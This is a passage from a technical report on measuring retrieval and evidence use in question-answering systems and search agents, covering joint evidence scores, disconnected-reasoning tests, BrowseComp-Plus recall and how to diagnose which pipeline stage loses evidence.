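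Memory can hide a reader's dependence on the passage. A reader might take a well-known date from the passage when the passage is there and recall it when it is not, so deleting the passage would leave the answer unchanged. Changing the date in the passage would reveal the dependence, unless the conflict with what the reader had learned led it to ignore the new date.

Comparing the answer with a closed-book run takes less compute, but it can show only that something in the pack probably mattered, not which passage did. Neither test requires the reader to give citations, so both also work on systems that return only an answer.

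### Scores that join the answer and its evidence

Some benchmarks give credit only when the answer and the evidence are both right. HotpotQA requires a system to list the sentences that support its answer. It compares the list with the gold sentences and multiplies the result by the answer score:

joint precision = word precision of the answer × precision of the listed sentences

joint recall = word recall of the answer × recall of the listed sentences

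joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Suppose a system answers "In 2014" to the Orla question and lists two sentences as evidence, the one from the company history and one from the guide to replacing the valve. The answer has a word precision of 1/2 and a word recall of 1. The list has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/2, since it includes one of the two gold sentences. Joint precision is 1/4, joint recall is 1/2, and joint F1 is 1/3. If the answer and the list swapped scores, joint F1 would still be 1/3, although the answer would be worse and the evidence better.

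In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a system labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A supported or refuted label earns credit only if it is correct and the sentences the system submits include at least one complete set of gold evidence. If a claim has several such sets, any one is enough, but part of a set earns no credit.

KILT adapts this idea to several tasks and adds a condition on ranking. Petroni and colleagues give points for an answer only if a complete provenance set is at the top of the system's page ranking. If a question needs two pages, those pages must rank first and second. The Orla ranking has the product sheet first and the company history eighth, so a correct answer would earn no points, even if the reader had received both pages in a pack of ten.

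These are some of KILT's results, where "RAG" is the model from the 2020 paper that introduced the name and BART + DPR is another system that combines a retriever with a reader:

| System | Task | Answer score | With the evidence condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART + DPR | FEVER claims | 86.7% | 47.7% |
| RAG | FEVER claims | 86.3% | 53.5% |
| RAG | Natural Questions | 44.4% | 32.7% |
| RAG | HotpotQA | 27.0% | 3.2% |

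The condition reverses the order of the two systems on FEVER. On HotpotQA, RAG kept credit for only about one in eight of its correct answers, though it may have had the evidence for the rest and lost credit because of the ranking condition.

An answer can earn KILT points without depending on the retrieved pages. Given no documents, BART labeled 78.9% of the FEVER claims correctly. A developer could take answers from such a model, attach pages found by a separate retriever, and earn KILT points. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence could come from a different system and that this is difficult to detect.

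Joint scores do expose correct answers that lack their evidence. But they also merge the stages again, as these five possible outcomes for the Orla question show:

| Outcome | Both gold passages in the pack? | Answer | Passages cited | Answer score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search failure | No | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| Misreading | Yes | 2011 | Both | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete citation | Yes | 2014 | Company history | 1 | 0 |
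| Guess | No | 2014 | Product sheet | 1 | 0 |
| Success | Yes | 2014 | Both | 1 | 1 |

Unlike the answer score, the joint score distinguishes the success from the incomplete citation and the guess. But it gives the same zero to four problems that need different fixes. Reporting coverage, correctness and citations separately for each question distinguishes these problems.

### Right answers from unconnected facts

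A model can answer correctly and identify all the right supporting facts without combining them. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with models of the time. One example asks which country became independent when the Cold War began. A model is meant to find the year the Cold War began, 1947, and then the country that became independent that year. But if only one paragraph mentions a country gaining independence at a stated time, a model can choose India without knowing when the Cold War began. It can separately pick out the only paragraph about the Cold War and list both paragraphs as its evidence.

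Their test, called DiRe for "disconnected reasoning", checks how far a model can get this way. Each HotpotQA question came with ten paragraphs, two of which were needed. The procedure was:

1. Remove the first supporting paragraph, run the model, and record its answer, its confidence and the evidence it lists.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the second one, and run the model again.
3. Take the more confident of the two answers, and merge the two lists of evidence.
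4. Score the result as if it came from a single run.

The model never sees both supporting paragraphs together, so it can't have connected them. When there are more than two supporting paragraphs, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups and keeps the best score. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide *n* paragraphs, so three paragraphs can be divided in three ways and four paragraphs in seven.

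XLNet, a strong model in 2020, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. The test attributed only 17.5 of those points to combining facts, about the same as for a much simpler model. XLNet beat the simpler model by 14 points on a joint score for answers and supporting paragraphs, but only 3 of those points came from combining facts. An XLNet model trained on the split paragraphs identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 without ever seeing them together.

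Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, ran the same test on four models, including XLNet. They also tried a training method that estimates what a model can predict from part of the text and separates this from what it learns by using all of it. These are the joint F1 scores for answers and supporting sentences:

| Model | All paragraphs | Split paragraphs | All, after the new training | Split, after the new training |
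|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.2 | 32.5 | 63.9 | 26.7 |
| XLNet | 68.0 | 34.6 | 67.9 | 33.6 |
| DFGN | 62.1 | 30.4 | 65.1 | 31.7 |
| HGN | 62.0 | 30.2 | 61.8 | 25.5 |

All four reached about half of their joint score without seeing the facts together. The new training reduced this for three of them, but most of it remained.

Trivedi and colleagues changed the test by adding versions of each question with a supporting paragraph missing. A model got credit only if it also recognised which versions lacked enough information. This lowered the answer score that XLNet could reach with split paragraphs from 59.8 to 40.7.

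These were small models trained on HotpotQA, so the figures do not apply to current readers. The test would also be unfair to a current reader that has memorised when the Cold War began. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that it penalises a model for connecting such a fact to one in the text. The test's lesson for designing questions still holds, though. In the Orla question, the news items about Corvane and Ostrey make the product sheet necessary. If Haldry Marine were the only firm in the collection with a recorded move, a reader could answer "2014" without finding out who makes the Orla.

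### Answers and citations in newer models

Banerjee and colleagues measured answers and citations together on much newer models. Their joint score, Ans+Evid, requires a correct answer and citations of every gold line in the prompt. Extra citations cost nothing, so the evidence half measures recall, not precision. These are the results on MultiHop-RAG when the prompt held every article with gold evidence and 20 others:

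| Reader | Questions | Correct, no citations requested | Correct, citations requested | Cited every gold line | Correct and cited every gold line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 82% | 86% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 68% | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 80% | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88% | 88.5% | 35% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 200 | 75% | 54% | 3% | 2% |
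| Nemotron | 200 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

When citations were requested, most of the correct answers lacked a complete set of them. Fewer may have lacked support, because a news article may state the same fact in several lines, and only a citation to the labeled line passes the test. Some gold facts may also be unnecessary for the answer.

Because the joint score ignores gold facts that the retriever missed, it can move in the opposite direction from answer quality. When GPT-5 received 200 retrieved passages instead of four, its correct answers rose from 58% to 76%, but its joint score fell from 34% to 22%. The larger pack contained 96% of the gold facts instead of 36%, so GPT-5 had to cite many more lines.

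**Two required facts.** A more controlled experiment hid two sentences in texts of up to a million characters. One gave a character's diet, for example that the character was vegan. The other gave the ingredients of a food, for example that Brandade is a fish dish. The question was which character could not eat Brandade. The models often cited one sentence much more reliably than the other:

| Reader | Cited the character's diet | Cited the ingredients |
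|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Banerjee and colleagues treat the missing citations as failures, which they are for a user who wants to check the whole argument. But GPT-4o's training data may well have included the fact that Brandade contains fish. If the model used that and not the sentence in the text, leaving out the citation was faithful. A missing citation for the character's diet is harder to justify, because that information could only have come from the text.

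In another version, the second sentence was a statement that contradicted world knowledge, such as that black coffee contains steamed milk. The models had to answer from the text alone, so the correct answer was that a lactose-intolerant character could not drink black coffee. Average answer accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and the joint score from 49.9% to 44.0%.

On average, contradiction did not widen the gap between the two scores, although Banerjee and colleagues conclude that it does. The gap was 26.3 points with true sentences and 25.2 with false ones, and the share of correct answers that also had complete citations fell only from 65% to 64%. The gap did widen for some models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which kept its answer accuracy while its joint score fell. For GLM-5.2, it shrank from 6 points to 2.

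The false sentence also works like the altered passage in a dependence test. A model that relied on what it learned about black coffee in training should not have named the lactose-intolerant character. The 69.2% accuracy therefore suggests that the models often used the text, though some may have picked the only character whose diet the text mentioned.

Asking for citations made some models answer correctly more often and others less often. In the MultiHop-RAG table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 14 points, or seven questions. GPT-5's score changed by two questions and Gemini 3 Flash's by one, which could easily be chance. On the larger sample, gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points and Nemotron lost 27.

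Banerjee and colleagues suggest that citing evidence helps some models reason. The requested format puts the line numbers before the answer, so a model must locate the evidence first. For weaker models, the extra task and the strict format may instead interfere. Results on long texts with one hidden sentence were also mixed. On questions that needed an extra step of inference, asking for citations raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 68.75% to 100% at 500,000 characters, but lowered GPT-4o's from 87.5% to 43.75% at 200,000. Each of these figures comes from only 16 cases.

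On the same kind of question, asking for a short explanation before the answer and its citations raised accuracy for every model, by an average of 12.3 points over the citation prompt alone. A prompt that asked for an explanation but no citations beat the citation prompt by 27.2 points, though it also dropped the strict output format, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. A developer who requests citations during testing but not in deployment may therefore get an accuracy figure that doesn't apply to the system people use.

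## How is evidence scored when the model runs its own searches?

In most of the experiments so far, a single search produced the evidence pack. A search agent is a language model that writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. A hard question can take dozens of searches, so researchers score the evidence over the whole run.

### Recall over a run

Write *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*ₘ for the sets of documents that an agent's *m* searches return. Then

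run recall = |*G* ∩ (*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₘ)| / |*G*|

The symbol ∪ merges sets, so a document found five times counts once. Suppose an agent working on the Orla question first searches for the pump's maker and finds the product sheet. Run recall at this point is 1/2. The agent then searches for "Haldry Marine head office" and finds the company history, which raises run recall to 1. It needed the name from the first search to write the second query.

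This makes it harder to say what went wrong when a run fails. If the agent mistook Corvane Pumps for the maker and searched for Corvane's move, the retriever would return the right results for that query, but the company history might never appear. The model would have caused that failure. But a bad first result can also cause a good model to search for the wrong thing next. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studied an agent whose next query depends on the top ten paragraphs from each search, and found that a document's usefulness in a single search does not predict its effect on the run.

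### BrowseComp-Plus

Most tests of search agents use the live web, where pages change and the search engine's method is secret. Nobody can list all the evidence an agent might have found, so recall can't be calculated. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents and tests agents on 830 questions.

The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard questions with short answers. One asks for a three-author publication about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, where one author is an assistant professor in West Bengal and another has a PhD. The answer is a work on the science of bread making.

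The labeling worked as follows:

1. OpenAI's o3 model received each question with its answer and searched the web for pages that supported each clue.
2. The researchers downloaded the pages and dropped questions with failed searches or missing pages, which left 1,005.
3. Student annotators marked the text that justified each clue and checked that the documents together answered the question. If they did not, the students looked for others for at least 20 minutes. 830 questions passed.
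4. The students also marked which documents contained the answer, even implicitly. If the answer is "7", an author's web page listing seven publications qualifies.

This took 14 students more than 400 hours, and their agreement on cross-checked samples averaged over 80%. A question has 6.1 evidence documents on average, of which 2.9 contain the answer. Chen and colleagues call the smaller set "gold documents", but this report calls them "answer documents" to avoid confusion with gold evidence in the wider sense. For the Orla question, the product sheet and the company history would both be evidence documents, but only the history would be an answer document.

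To add hard negatives, or near misses, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected Google's results for each. This added an average of 76 per question. Some unlabeled evidence may remain in the collection, and the labels may favor pages that o3 finds easily.

### One model, two retrievers

With a fixed collection, researchers can change the retriever while keeping the model, or the reverse. In these tests each search returned five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens. All figures are percentages, and recall covers the evidence documents found over the whole run:

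| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Recall, BM25 | Recall, Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 79.0 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 23.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 16.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

Replacing BM25 with the dense retriever more than doubled Claude Opus 4's accuracy. But with the same retriever, recall ranged from 7.8% to 79.0% across models. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, and GPT-5 searched about 22 times.

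GPT-5's queries found more of the evidence than a single search using the full question. With BM25, the top 100 results for the full question contained 4.7% of the evidence documents, while GPT-5's queries found 61.7% and returned at most about 116 results per question. With the dense retriever, the figures were 47.7% and 79.0%, so GPT-5's queries closed much of the gap between the two retrievers.

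Agents don't always improve on a single search. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether they can find the papers that inspired a new piece of research. The retriever's top 100 results contained 70% of the labeled papers, but all the searches in an agent's run together returned only about half.

### Whose fault is a missed document?

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six newer agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same dense retriever:

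| Agent | Accuracy | Recall of answer documents | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

Accuracy followed recall closely, but the agent that searched most was the least accurate. This doesn't mean that searching is harmful, because agents keep searching when they haven't found the answer, and failed runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of a single model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, its searches rose from about 2 to 18 and its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 42.9%.

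Recall varied by 26 points across agents with the retriever fixed, so the agents' behavior explains why one finds more evidence than another. Liu and Zhu conclude from this that missed evidence is a failure of the queries and not of the retriever. But the retriever may still have contributed to any particular failure, since a better one might have found the document from the same poor query.

A poor index can also lower recall. In *Self-Evolving Search Index*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept gpt-oss-120b and BM25 and changed only the searchable descriptions attached to each document. A language model rewrote these descriptions after diagnosing weak search results. Recall rose from 37.5% to 65.8% and accuracy from 31.1% to 58.9%, with fewer searches.

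Precision over a run is usually low. Kimi K2.6's searches returned 60.5 distinct documents per question, so precision would have been only about 10% even if it had found all 6.1 evidence documents. Much of the non-evidence text can arrive after the first evidence document. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) found that this share was 58% for an agent using BM25, counting only runs that eventually reached evidence.

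### Perfect evidence and newer results

Chen and colleagues also ran an oracle test, giving GPT-4.1 all the labeled documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it searched with the dense retriever. The annotators confirmed that the questions it missed could be answered from the documents. An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues' *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), reports that Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% on the oracle test and 10.4% when it had to search. GPT-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 10 points when they were given the documents and by 25 points when they had to search.

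Some of GPT-4.1's 58-point gap comes from truncated documents rather than missed ones. In the search condition, it received only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, no answer document contains the answer in those tokens. Retrieving such a document still raises recall, even though the text the agent receives doesn't include the answer. When GPT-4.1 could open complete documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

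In Liu and Zhu's oracle test, GPT-4o was almost as accurate with the answer documents alone (87.4%) as with all the evidence documents (87.5%). Like the bridge passages in single-search tests, the other evidence documents may matter to the search but not to the reader. Accuracy can therefore exceed recall of all the evidence documents. Repeated facts further weaken the link between recall and accuracy. *CORE* (2026) reports agents whose accuracy was well above their evidence recall on a version of the test in which many documents state the same facts and verified duplicates count as evidence.

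Accuracy has risen since the first tests. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, report 83.1% accuracy for GPT-5.5 using only BM25. Small differences between papers mean little because the papers use different judge models. GPT-5's original BM25 answers scored 55.9% with Chen and colleagues' judge and 58.3% with Hsu and colleagues' judge.

BM25's settings matter much more. The usual settings suit short texts, but BrowseComp-Plus documents average over 5,000 words. On 100 questions, retuning BM25 for long documents raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%. The earlier comparison of retrievers may therefore have understated how well keyword search works, although Hsu and colleagues chose their settings using questions from the benchmark itself.

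### Surfaced, previewed, opened and cited

The official BrowseComp-Plus leaderboard counts every document that an agent's searches ever retrieved. This works when the agent sees everything the search returns. In Pi-Serini, the agent built by Hsu and colleagues, each search retrieves up to 1,000 documents and stores the list, but the model sees excerpts from only the top five. It can then browse further down the list or open a document. The software therefore records four sets:

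- **Surfaced:** documents that a search returned, whether or not the model saw them.
- **Previewed:** documents whose excerpts the model saw.
- **Opened:** documents the model chose to read.
- **Cited:** documents the final answer refers to.

If the Orla company history ranked 300th, it would count as surfaced, but the model would see it only by browsing that far. Models browsed less than once per question on average.

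| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Evidence surfaced | 94.1% | 81.2% | 94.7% |
| Evidence previewed | 58.2% | 43.3% | 73.6% |
| Evidence opened or cited | 40.9% | 30.4% | 58.9% |
| Answer documents previewed | 60.1% | 52.5% | 72.9% |
| Searches per question | 31.8 | 6.8 | 13.5 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same surfaced recall, but GPT-5.5's accuracy is 28 points higher. Haiku's surfaced recall is high largely because it ran so many searches. At 1,000 documents each, its 31.8 searches could return nearly a third of the collection, compared with about 7% for Claude Opus 4.7's searches. GPT-5.5 saw excerpts from much more of the evidence than Haiku did, which probably explains part of its lead in accuracy.

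Previewed recall doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy. Haiku surfaced, previewed and opened or cited more of the evidence than Opus, yet was 15 points less accurate. Opus may have read its evidence better, needed less of it, or known more of the answers already. Hsu and colleagues did not test these models closed-book, so the scores can't separate these explanations.

Increasing only the search depth can raise surfaced recall without much benefit to the model. With GPT-5.4, retrieving 1,000 documents per search instead of five raised surfaced recall from 70.5% to 95.8%. Previewed recall also started at 70.5%, but it did not exceed 74.7% at any depth.

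The same distinction matters when comparing Pi-Serini with the original GPT-5 agent that used BM25. Surfaced recall rose from 61.7% to 90.5% and accuracy from 58.3% to 74.6%. But the original agent received an excerpt from every document it retrieved, while Pi-Serini's previewed recall was only 62.7%. The model therefore saw almost the same share of the evidence documents in both systems, so other changes, such as being able to open complete documents, must account for much of the accuracy gain.

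Hsu and colleagues also compared how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote their queries. One question asked for a school mentioned in an interview with an artist from a town of about 114,000 people. Opus took a musician's name from an early result and kept searching for that person, adding unverified details about Italy and music schools to its queries. Hsu and colleagues call this error premature branch commitment. GPT-5.5's first candidate, the town of Warrington, was also wrong. When that search failed, GPT-5.5 returned to the clue about the town's population and the history of its spelling, identified Crawley, and found the right artist.

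### Searching or confirming a guess?

An agent can also start from a remembered answer and search only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) calls heavy reliance on remembered knowledge "Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence" and presents three tests of it.

In the closed-book test, models solved up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without any tools. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, which gives higher scores than a single attempt.

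The second test used BrowseComp-Plus with all the evidence and answer documents removed from the index. The agents could still search, but could find only hard negatives and irrelevant documents. These are again the shares of questions solved in four attempts:

| Model | Closed-book | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
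| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| **Average** | **26.1%** | **6.2%** |

The third test followed the agents' searches. More than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When a search returned supporting evidence, it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

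The researchers conclude that agents search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and that the process fails when no confirmation is available. They argue that a robust agent would have kept a plausible answer when its searches found nothing.

But many users would want an agent that has searched the collection and found no support to say so, and this test gives such a reply no credit. The closed-book prompt also told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the search prompt given to most of them told them to "avoid unsupported speculation". As in single-search systems, a change of wording like this can turn many correct guesses into refusals. The Kimi models had a different search prompt, so this may not explain their large drops.

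Another possible cause is that the altered index still contained dozens of documents per question that resembled the evidence, and some may have led the models away from correct answers. The paper does not report how many of the lost answers became refusals and how many became wrong answers. That breakdown would help to separate the two explanations. A fairer test would give the models the same instructions in both conditions, asking for a best guess and a statement of whether the documents support it.

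The other results are also open to interpretation. A query based on the model's own idea can be a sensible way to search. In one of Liu and Zhu's examples, Kimi K2.6 had to identify a US state from clues about its capital and governor. It went through candidate states one by one until it reached Idaho, while GLM 5.1 settled on a region of India and explained away the clues that did not fit. Evidence that a model appears to ignore may simply repeat what it has already found.

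Liu and Zhu provide some evidence that agents need the documents. On 366 questions where some agents found an answer document and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Memory alone therefore rarely produced a correct answer in these runs, though Liu and Zhu acknowledge that it may have helped the successful agents decide what to search for. Reliance on memory varies widely between models. In *CORE*, Tongyi DeepResearch answered only 4.58% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without the collection, and 70.84% with an improved search tool.

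### Recent and obscure facts

LiveBrowseComp uses 335 new questions to keep models from answering from memory. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the test was built. The facts come from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities, and the test excludes widely reported events. Reviewers rejected a question if older pages could replace all the recent ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

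Every model tested scored below 2% closed-book. With search, accuracy averaged over four attempts ranged from 28.0% to 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), which suggests the new questions are not simply harder.

The scores plausibly fell because the models could no longer rely on remembered answers, but the pattern across models supports this only weakly. MiniMax M2.5 had by far the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp, yet it fell by 32 points, about as much as Kimi K2.5, which had scored less than half as high closed-book. Recent and obscure pages may also be harder to find through the single search service that all the agents used.

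The protection is also temporary, since later models will train on newer text. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) instead checked its 423 questions by having several models attempt them without internet access. The best system in its tests reached 31.68%.

Unlike BrowseComp-Plus, LiveBrowseComp runs on the live web and reports only whether answers are correct, so researchers can't tell from a low score whether an agent failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. However, the question writers recorded the pages that led to each answer. Researchers could use those records and the benchmark's archived copies to build a fixed, labeled collection of recent documents, and measure evidence recall on it while agents get little help from memory.

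## How can the scores locate and repair a failing stage?

When a retrieval system gives a wrong answer, its users often can't tell whether the search missed the information or the model misread it. *RAGTrace* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this difficulty from interviews with 12 language-model researchers and specialists from other fields. Measuring coverage after every stage, not just in the final pack, shows where the evidence disappeared.

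### Counting the losses

For each test question, the developer saves the first search results, the reranked list, the exact prompt and the answer, then counts how many questions have full coverage at each point. Suppose a test of 200 questions gives these counts:

| Condition | Questions | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the test set | 200 | – |
| All evidence in the first search results | 170 | 30 |
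| All evidence still there after reranking and trimming | 130 | 40 |
| All evidence in the pack and the answer correct | 104 | 26 |

The system also correctly answers 14 of the 70 questions without full coverage, so it gets 118 right in total, or 59%. The losses add up to 96 questions, but only 82 answers are wrong, because those 14 count toward accuracy like any other correct answers.

With complete evidence, the reader answers 104 of 130 questions correctly, or 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 130), about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 73% to 87%. The numbers of questions lost at the search and reranking stages differ by 10, with a standard error of about 8, so this test can't establish which stage loses more.

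Comparing two versions of a stage on the same questions can detect smaller differences than comparing them on different questions. Suppose a new reader gets the same 130 packs as the old one, corrects 12 of its errors and makes 3 new ones. The score rises from 80% to 87%, which would be within the margin of error if the two readers had answered different questions. But if the readers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 among the 15 questions where their results differed would occur only about 3.5% of the time.

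Coverage has to be defined the same way at every stage. Muthyam counted a search as successful if it returned the right paragraph, but a pack as successful if it contained the wording of the answer. In one run with deliberately corrupted search results, the searches succeeded for 59.2% of questions and the packs for 60.8%, which wrongly suggests that evidence appeared after the search. The pack figure can be higher because a short answer such as "South" can easily occur in an unrelated passage.

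Evidence can also disappear before the search. In the same study, splitting documents into 80-token passages and discarding very short fragments destroyed the answers to 23 of 500 questions, compared with 3 for 140-token passages. Some of the 30 questions lost at the search stage in the worked example might have the same cause, so the developer should check whether the gold text is intact in the index.

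### What each repair could gain

The stage with the largest loss isn't always the best one to repair. These are forecasts for the worked example if one stage stopped losing questions and the others kept their present success rates:

| Repair | Questions with full coverage | Correct answers | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 118 | – |
| Perfect first search | 153 | 132 | 7 points |
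| Perfect reranking and trimming | 170 | 142 | 12 points |
| Perfect reading of complete packs | 130 | 144 | 13 points |
| All three | 200 | 200 | 41 points |

Improving the reader offers the largest gain, even though the reader loses the fewest questions, because each error it stops making adds a whole correct answer. Restoring the evidence for a question only raises its chance of a correct answer from 20% to 80%. Improving the first search gains even less, since reranking and trimming would discard some of the evidence it found. The newly covered questions may also be harder than those already covered, which would reduce the gain from restoring their evidence.

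The three repairs gain a total of 32 points when made separately but 41 when made together, because extra evidence helps a better reader more.

Repairs can also overlap, so that combining them gains less than the sum of their separate gains. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) started from a system with an nDCG of 0.412. Adding up the gains from its components, each tested alone, predicted 0.667, but the combined system reached 0.483, a gain 28% as large as predicted. Some components did much the same job. For example, one wrote a hypothetical answer to use as the search query and another reranked the results, and both improved the match between question and passages. nDCG measures how well passages are ranked, so these figures don't show how much the answers improved.

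Overlap isn't inevitable. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested four features of a pipeline in combination and found that their effects on quality mostly added up, with one possible overlap. A developer considering two repairs therefore needs four runs, with neither repair, each one alone, and both:

interaction = score with both − score with A − score with B + score with neither

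A positive result means that the repairs help each other, and a negative one means that they overlap.

### Controlled tests

The stage counts show where evidence disappears, but not why, and they don't explain the reader's errors. Controlled tests change one part of the system and keep the rest:

| Test | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The reader gets no pack | Answers available without retrieval |
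| Oracle | The gold evidence replaces the pack | Errors that better retrieval would not fix |
| Another reader | A different model gets the same packs | The reader's share of the errors |
| Near misses removed | Only the non-supporting passages change | Harm from distracting text |
| Larger *k* | The search returns more passages | Evidence just below the cut-off |

The closed-book test needs a different prompt, which can change the result. An oracle condition may understate what a reader can do, as the AuthTrace experiments with complete articles suggested. Judging by its title, *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of scientific questions, found that repeated searching did better than ideal evidence.

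Removing near misses also shortens the prompt, so a fair test replaces them with unrelated passages of the same length. *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a version of this test for single questions, in which a developer removes a suspicious passage and generates the answer again. If removing the Corvane Pumps item changed an Orla answer from 2011 to 2014, that item probably caused the error, provided that removing a harmless passage did not have the same effect.

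When testing a larger *k*, the developer should record both coverage and correctness. The necessary *k* may be too large to be practical. In one test on million-character texts, Banerjee and colleagues had to retrieve 920 lines, or about 217,000 characters, to get both required facts.

The same approach works for how documents are split. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) changed the splitting method but kept the same retriever and reader (GPT-4.1). Its score for the completeness of retrieved evidence rose from 58.1% to 67.7%, and answer correctness from 70.1% to 78.0%. The system answered 65 of 99 questions instead of 49, as one would expect if incomplete evidence had been causing refusals.

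The counts and tests together suggest where to look:

| Pattern | Likely fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low coverage in the first search | Splitting, indexing or search | Look for the gold text in the index, then rewrite the query or raise *k* |
| At least one gold item found, but rarely all | A single search can't reach the linked document | Search again with the name found in the first results |
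| High coverage in the first search, low in the pack | Reranking or trimming | Skip the reranker, then relax the cut-off |
| Full coverage and wrong answers, but a good oracle score | Distracting text or a long prompt | Replace the near misses with unrelated text |
| Full coverage and wrong answers, and a poor oracle score | Reader, labels or grading | Try another reader and check a sample by hand |
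| Low coverage but high accuracy | Memory, guessing or missing labels | Run closed-book and look for unlabeled evidence |
| Lower accuracy with retrieval than closed-book | Misleading passages or a restrictive prompt | Change the passages and the instructions separately |
| Many refusals on answerable questions | Missing evidence or an overcautious reader | Compare refusals with and without full coverage |

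### Rules for assigning an error to a stage

Some researchers have tried to automate this diagnosis. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, list 16 types of error: three in splitting documents, three in search, two in reranking and eight in writing the answer. In one splitting error, the search missed a passage on why "the country" has so many typhoons because the Philippines was named in a different passage. In one search error, a question was about two companies, but all the top passages concerned only one of them.

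Naming the types doesn't determine which one applies to a given wrong answer. Leung and colleagues assign a stage by working backwards:

1. If more than half of the gold passages reached the reader, the error belongs to the reader.
2. Otherwise, if recall fell during reranking, it belongs to the reranker.
3. Otherwise, if the gold passages lack key concepts from the question, it belongs to the splitting stage.
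4. Otherwise, it belongs to the search.

Tian and colleagues work forwards instead, adapting Barnett and colleagues' list of seven failure points. Their method first checks for unanswerable questions and badly formatted replies. It then assigns an error to the search if fewer than 70% of the gold sentences are among the reranker's candidates, to the ranking if enough are among the candidates but fewer than 70% reach the pack, and to the reader otherwise.

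The thresholds can lead to different diagnoses of the same wrong answer:

| Gold items in the pack | More than half | At least 70% | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | Earlier stage | Earlier stage | Earlier stage |
| 2 of 3 | Reader | Earlier stage | Earlier stage |
| 3 of 4 | Reader | Reader | Earlier stage |

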